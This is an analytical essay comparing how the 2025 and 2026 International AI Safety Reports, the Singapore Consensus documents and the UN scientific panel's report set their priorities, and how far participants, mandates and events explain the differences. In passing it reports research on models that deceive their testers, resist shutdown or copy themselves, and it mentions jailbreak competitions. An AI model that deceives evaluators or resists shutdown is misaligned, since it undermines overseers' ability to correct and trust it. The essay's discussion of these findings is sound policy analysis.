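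Among the 43 people who described themselves, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main expertise and 7% named public policy. About half worked in academia, most of the others in industry or non-profits, and one in government. Each of the leading areas received three to 16 ratings, so splitting the ranking by employer, discipline or region would leave many groups with one or two people. We could learn more from a larger survey that also asked researchers to rate areas they don't work on and published the results for each type of respondent.

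Until then, the medical studies are the best guide to how such rankings might differ. They give good reason to expect differences by discipline and some reason to expect differences by employer, since people judge rules more harshly when they have to follow them. The studies show no clear pattern by country, but this may not hold for AI, because doctors in different countries aren't competing to build what they are judging.

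## Did the choice of participants change the priorities in the AI safety documents?

The choice of participants probably changed these documents less than the scope that organisers set and the events of the past year did. Participants' influence is easiest to see in individual passages, such as the UN panel's pages on the world's languages, which draw on research by two panel members. But a chair or a small committee decides the scope, so the choice of those few people still matters a lot.

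Priorities can change for four reasons. New people may have written the document. The organisers may have given the writers a different mandate (their task and its limits). Something may have happened, such as a wave of cyberattacks. Or researchers may have found new evidence about an existing risk.

The medical experiments varied one thing at a time, but several things changed at once in the AI safety documents. Comparing them is still useful where the explanations predict different results. For example, if new members caused a change, a group with other members probably wouldn't have made the same change in the same year.

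| Comparison | Difference in people | Difference in priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report, 2025 and 2026 | Same chair and nearly the same senior advisers, but 20 of the 33 writers were new | Bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright lost their sections |
| Singapore, 2025 and 2026 | Committee grew from eight to 14; Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei sent people for the first time | Societal resilience became a fourth area; more on misuse and open-weight models; companion report on AI agents |
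| Safety report and UN report, both 2026 | Bengio leads both, with few other members in common | The UN report has much more on languages, unequal access and children, and less on loss of control |

### The safety report drops four topics

The 2026 International AI Safety Report dropped the sections on bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. It also dropped the sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research. The part on systemic risks, which come from the wide use of AI rather than from a single attack or fault, shrank from six sections to two, which cover the labour market and human autonomy.

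Five specialists in the dropped topics are on the UK government's contributor list for the 2025 edition but did not write for the 2026 edition. Emma Strubell, Hoda Heidari and Deborah Raji work on energy use and bias, Shayne Longpre on training data and copyright, and Florian Tramèr on privacy.

These people more likely left because their topics had been dropped than the other way around. Bengio's two advisers during the planning phase from February to July 2025, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, had both led work on the broader first edition. They could have recruited specialists in privacy or copyright again if the plan had called for them. The new writing group also included Usman Gohar, who has published on fairness in machine learning and could have written about bias.

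The departures alone prove little, because only 13 writers stayed. Julian Michael, who works on how to oversee advanced models, also left, but the report still covers his subject.

Bengio and nearly all the senior advisers worked on both the broad edition and the narrow one that followed, so it is hard to explain the change by their personal interests alone.

Bengio writes in his foreword that he narrowed the report's scope "following extensive consultation", but he doesn't say whom he consulted. The report now covers "emerging risks", which he and his colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He argues that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the UN panel's work. The first argument is a good one, because a minister can get advice on copyright from many lawyers, but few people can tell her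 whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon.

The original mandate, however, did not require the cut. Bengio and colleagues cite the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit. The declaration emphasises risks from frontier AI, including misuse and loss of control, but also recognises effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The first edition covered both kinds of risk under the same declaration.

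The definition of emerging risks doesn't settle every case either, so someone had to judge what to keep. Leaving out copyright disputes makes sense, because they are mostly about data that companies have already used and would continue even if models stopped improving. Excluding environmental effects is harder to justify, because training larger frontier models is one cause of rising energy use. The labour market kept its section, although AI's effect on jobs depends on how widely employers adopt it as well as on how capable the best models are.

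New evidence is the weakest explanation for the change in priorities, because nothing suggests that the dropped problems had become smaller. Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that environmental impacts were growing significantly, as was evidence of discrimination by poorly designed AI systems.

Bengio and his advisers probably narrowed the scope first and then looked for writers to fit it. If so, specialists were missing because the scope had changed. A few people made that decision, and their mandate allowed them to choose either scope.

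### The UN panel barely picks them up

Dividing the work with the UN panel was a reasonable plan, but it was risky because nobody could know what the panel's members would write about. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, the same month the safety report came out.

So far, the panel has written little about some of these topics. Its main text mentions copyright twice, once in a remark about training data and once in a list of laws that may need to adapt. It discusses environmental effects in one paragraph among the findings on security and another in the list of evidence gaps, and bias in a few short entries. It covers privacy more fully, with passages on surveillance and on the personal data that people share with AI companions.

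The panel wrote its report quickly and calls it preliminary. It may publish a separate brief on AI and the environment, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. For now, though, the two 2026 reports together probably contain less information about copyright than the 2025 safety report alone.

### Singapore adds a fourth area

The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* covered societal resilience, or preparing society for failures, in a short section of its area on controlling systems after release. That area also had a section on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem, for example by tracking where models and data come from. In the 2026 Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth area of research.

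Part of this change is therefore relabeling. The new area takes over ecosystem monitoring and adds a section on infrastructure for AI agents. Going by the tables of contents, the two older sections took up three of the 24 pages on research in 2025 (about an eighth), and the new area takes up six of 34 (just over a sixth).

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gained more. In 2025 they appeared mainly in a passage on tampering, which warned that users could undo the safeguards with a few dozen steps of extra training. In 2026 they have their own section and their own list of priorities. Misuse also gets more attention throughout. Bengio and colleagues justify these changes with a mix of incidents and test results:

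| Subject | What they cite | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Realistic AI videos that appear to show child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000% from 2024 to 2025 | Incidents |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model for largely automated attacks | Incident |
| Software flaws | The number found in some critical software rose by over 1,000% | New capability |
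| Biological weapons | Several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of misuse | Developers' tests |
| Open-weight models | They are three to 12 months behind the best closed models | Comparison of test scores |
| Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safeguards | A competition found over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems | Test |

The evidence varies in strength. A 26,000% rise must start from a very small number, although the harm is real and other figures support it. The evidence for biological weapons includes no incident. Bengio and colleagues warn that a major AI-assisted attack "may be possible within months or years", a forecast based largely on what developers report about their own models.

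The UN panel is a useful check on whether events or participants caused the new emphasis. Very few of its members went to Singapore, yet its report from the same month covers many of the same topics. Both documents cite a finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. Both also discuss Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. As an example of the jump in this ability, the UN panel reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

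Two largely separate groups noticed the same events, so a different committee in Singapore would probably have noticed them too, though it might have drawn other conclusions. However, Bengio helped to lead both projects, and both groups relied on the same developers for news about models such as Mythos.

Changes in company participation don't explain the new emphasis on open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly sell access to closed models, so they have a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open ones. Together they had four contributors, down from seven. Organisations that publish open models, such as Alibaba and Shanghai AI Lab, sent more people than before, and the director of Shanghai AI Lab joined the committee. These changes would lead one to expect a milder text about open models, but it became more critical, although it also mentions their benefits for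 research and customisation.

The change in membership also doesn't explain a cut to the section on assessing loss of control. In 2025, the section included a statement from the safety report that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is in the next several years, with some finding it implausible and others likely. The corresponding section in 2026 omits this. Yet a smaller share of the 2026 committee had publicly warned of catastrophe, which should have made more room for doubt.

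New evidence explains part of this. Researchers have since tested whether models resist being shut down or copy themselves to other computers. Bengio and colleagues caution that these results concern single abilities and don't show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. But the experiments can't be used to estimate how likely a full loss of control is, and nothing in the section suggests that experts now agree about it, so the 2025 statement should have stayed in.

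### A companion report for the agent industry

The 2026 document comes with a second report, on managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This report has about 30 pages before its references, nearly as many as the research priorities. It sets out ten principles, including least privilege, which means giving an agent access only to what its task requires. An agent that books flights needs a calendar and a payment method, but not the user's medical records. Another principle is interruptibility, which means that a person can stop an agent in the middle of a task.

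Events clearly affected the priorities too. Companies released many more agents in 2025, and the open-source agent OpenClaw and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. The UN panel responded to the same trend and called agents a "step change" for governance.

But the two groups framed the problem differently. Bengio and colleagues describe doubts about reliability and security as a barrier to adoption, and say that the companion report meets a "timely and pertinent need from the industry". The UN panel is more concerned with cases where an agent causes harm and nobody can identify the person responsible, and it wants rules on liability and incident reporting to deal with them. A business that wants to deploy agents would find the Singapore text more useful, and a justice ministry would get more from the UN text.

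This is the change in the Singapore document that company participants are most likely to have influenced. The companion report draws on what frontier developers told the organisers about their own practices, and the head of the developers' industry forum joined the steering committee that year. Developers know which controls work in real products, so it made sense to ask them. But a report on leading practices tends to miss safeguards that no developer has adopted yet. The companion report partly makes up for this by also using academic research and government frameworks, and by listing open problems, especially with groups of interacting agents.

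The mandate matters here too. Liability belongs to policy research, which the organisers had excluded from the main report in both years.

### Research that competitors can share

Both Singapore documents label some research as an "area of mutual interest". In 2025 this meant research and information that developers would have their own interest in sharing widely. The 2026 definition is looser and covers anything they can work on together with "minimal downside risks". The idea comes from a paper by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, which the 2026 text misdates to 2005. Bucknall led a chapter of the 2026 safety report and contributed in Singapore that year.

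The argument is that competitors should be willing to cooperate on a safety topic when two conditions hold. The first is that accidents or attacks involving AI would hurt everyone, because harm crosses borders and a few famous incidents can turn the public against the whole technology. The second is that the research gives a company little advantage over its rivals, so it loses little by sharing the results.

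| Research | Why rivals might share it |
|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Developers can agree on when a model needs stronger safeguards |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | A developer that discovers a global risk can warn the others |
| Verification tools | A company or state can prove that it is keeping a promise without revealing its secrets |
| Safety of open-weight models | Nobody can recall a model after its release, and misuse can happen in any country |

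The 2025 text also contains an example that only partly passes, because sharing a warning about a dangerous ability helps everyone, but sharing the method that elicited it could help someone misuse the model.

This is a sensible way to find common ground between American and Chinese researchers, and it may have been the only practical one. It works less well as a guide to which problems matter most. Suppose two companies sell chatbots, and one finds a prompt that makes any chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus. It can tell its rival with little to lose, and both are safer. It then finds that its own chatbot keeps lonely users talking for hours by flattering them. Fixing this may lose it customers, and telling its rival how the flattery works may lose it even more. The second problem could affect far more people, but the companies have much less reason to cooperate on it.

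Similar difficulties arise with copyright, where the developer's gain is often a writer's or artist's loss, and with market concentration, which benefits the leading companies. The interests that count are those of companies and countries that compete in AI, not those of workers, users or countries without an AI industry. The argument about public backlash also gives more weight to dramatic harms, such as a cyberattack on a hospital that makes headlines around the world, than to harms that may never make headlines, such as a biased system that wrongly rejects one loan applicant in 50.

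Even the claim that no organisation benefits from an incident is doubtful. If one company's model helps criminals rob a bank, some of the company's customers may move to a competitor.

Bengio and colleagues don't limit their list to topics of mutual interest. They say the document also covers areas where parties compete, and its priorities include reducing flattery and giving outside testers secure access to models, both of which place some burden on developers. The mutual-interest label may still affect funding, because governments and companies looking for something to fund together will probably start with the topics that have it.

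The core argument is nearly the same in both years, so the change of committee can't explain this approach. The approach fits the purpose of the meeting, which was to bring together people from rival companies and countries and produce something they could all support.

### Two reports led by Bengio

Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, but the two 2026 reports have quite different contents. The table gives approximate page counts, based on the contents page for the safety report and on adding up passages for the UN report.

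| Topic | UN preliminary report | Safety report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 2 pages | No section |
| Unequal access to AI and its development | 4 pages | No section |
| Children's rights | 2 pages | No section |
| Information integrity | 5 pages | 7 pages, on influence and manipulation |
| Loss of control | 1 page, in scattered passages | 8 pages |

A topic without its own section may still come up elsewhere in the document. For example, the safety report notes that people in different regions use AI at very different rates.

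The main text of the safety report is more than three times as long as that of the UN report, so it is fairer to compare shares of the text than lengths. Loss of control is the safety report's longest section on any risk, at about 6% of the report, but it takes up less than 3% of the UN report. Information integrity takes up about 5% of the safety report and 13% of the UN report.

According to the UN material, AI works well in only a few of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In tests with Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, a translation system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel estimates that over 1,000 languages already have the data and other foundations for better AI, but developers don't serve them.

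On unequal access, the panel argues that using AI is different from having a say in it. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. A country that depends on a foreign model can lose access to it, and the model's safeguards may not fit local conditions.

The mandate explains most of these differences. The General Assembly asked the panel to assess the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as its risks, and to inform efforts to help poorer countries use it. A panel with that task could hardly leave out unequal access. Bengio also chaired the 2025 safety report, which had a section on the gap between countries, so having him as chair doesn't keep such topics out.

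Events between the two reports explain a smaller part of the difference in priorities. The UN report has almost two pages on Mythos and similar models, and Anthropic announced Mythos two months after the safety report came out.

The choice of participants seems to matter more for how much space each topic got. The resolution would have allowed a report with one paragraph on languages, but the panel includes Anna Korhonen, who co-wrote the paper behind the report's main figures on languages, and Tuka Alhanai, who has worked on improving AI for African languages. It also had Sonia Livingstone, a leading specialist in children's rights.

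The UN report gives loss of control less space, but its claims are no more cautious. The panel writes that the risk "grows significantly" as agents get more freedom, and that current oversight can't manage it adequately. Both Singapore documents add, citing the safety report, that today's systems are not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. The UN report omits this qualification, even though few of the panel's members are known to have warned of catastrophe. The short format may explain the omission, since writers often cut qualifications first to save space.

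The panel's evidence on this point is also thin in places. To support its statement that reliable methods of keeping control remain underdeveloped, the panel cites a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on how to build an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. That paper is too old to show what methods existed in 2026.

### Do the UN priorities mirror the members' research?

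Tucker and colleagues think the UN report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives "much thinner treatment" to existing harms and inequalities. They say this emphasis mirrors the research of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they don't doubt those members' integrity. They object that the panel hasn't explained how it ranked its topics. The report says only that it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks.

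The claim about how much space the document gives each topic is mostly wrong. The word "catastrophic" appears twice in 39 pages of main text, and extinction isn't mentioned. The chapter that presents the main evidence has eight sections. Three are about the concentration of AI and unequal access to it, and two are about information and human rights. Only two deal mainly with the dangers of advanced systems, one on the difficulty of testing them and one on agents.

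Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case on order and tone. The evidence chapter opens with a chart of rising test scores and then turns to models that deceive their testers. Some of the strongest language is about agents, which the panel says demand action. The panel gives discrimination only a few lines, mostly to state that it happens and which groups it affects.

Their description fits the launch of the report better than the report itself. The United Nations (2026) press release of 1 July quoted Bengio as saying that science can't guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, spoke of risks "to our species". Ressa's three headlines at the launch briefing (published by the United Nations as an automatic transcript) were that progress isn't slowing, power is concentrating and control isn't guaranteed. Bengio spoke at length about AI that designs its own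 successors, a subject the report covers in only a few lines. He stressed that this was one of several plausible scenarios and that he didn't know which would happen. A journalist who followed only the launch would still have thought that the report was mainly about frontier AI.

The claim that the report mirrors its members' research is largely right, and it holds for much more than catastrophic risk. The panel relies on Bengio's safety report for several statements about testing and control. It also takes a full page to explain why chatbots write fluent but false sentences, adapting an article that panel member Bernhard Schölkopf co-wrote. The pages on languages use Korhonen's work. Information integrity, Ressa's subject for many years, gets more space than any other topic in the table.

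What Ressa called the report's strongest directional claim also came from her field. The panel says the most urgent change in governance is to regulate the systems that spread and target content, instead of policing single posts. That is close to a recommendation, and the panel's mandate forbids recommendations. Ressa credited other members with the section, but it matches what she has argued for years as a journalist. Prominent members seem to have influenced the report, in her case by drawing more attention to a harm that already exists.

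Some of this is unavoidable, because the UN chose these people for their expertise and people in a hurry write about what they know. Ressa said the panel wrote the report in about a month and a half. She also said she had learned a lot from Leslie Teo, an economist on the panel, who went through much of the economics with the other members.

The co-chairs' account of how the panel reached agreement addresses part of the criticism. With 40 scientists from different backgrounds, Ressa said, "you build toward the center", and the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. If so, a few worried members could not simply have inserted their own views. But negotiation works on claims already in the draft, so it doesn't explain why the draft covered loss of control and hardly mentioned copyright.

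She also called the findings "the minimum we all agree on", but the report's disclaimer says that no member has to endorse every point. A reader can't tell which findings all 40 members accept.

Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of smoothing over disagreement, which is only partly true. The report lists seven areas where the evidence is too weak for confident conclusions, including jobs and the environment. It gives forecasts of AI's economic effects that differ by a factor of ten, and it notes in a passage on election deepfakes that some experts dispute whether AI interfered at all. But it doesn't mention that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, which is the disagreement a reader would most need to know about.

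Tucker and colleagues also criticize the panel for dwelling on the weaknesses of governance instead of building on existing laws. The panel in fact writes that most of the necessary instruments exist and that the open question is how to apply them. It describes how European data protection authorities used human rights considerations in more than 700 decisions. But the panel doesn't discuss China's binding rules on algorithms or the Council of Europe's AI treaty in its main text, and Tucker and colleagues name both.

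They recommend that the panel publish its method for selecting priorities, along with summaries of its meetings and its responses to outside experts. A list of who drafted each section would also help, because readers could check whether the members who proposed a topic also judged its importance. Ressa mentioned that the panel has working groups, but the report doesn't list their members.
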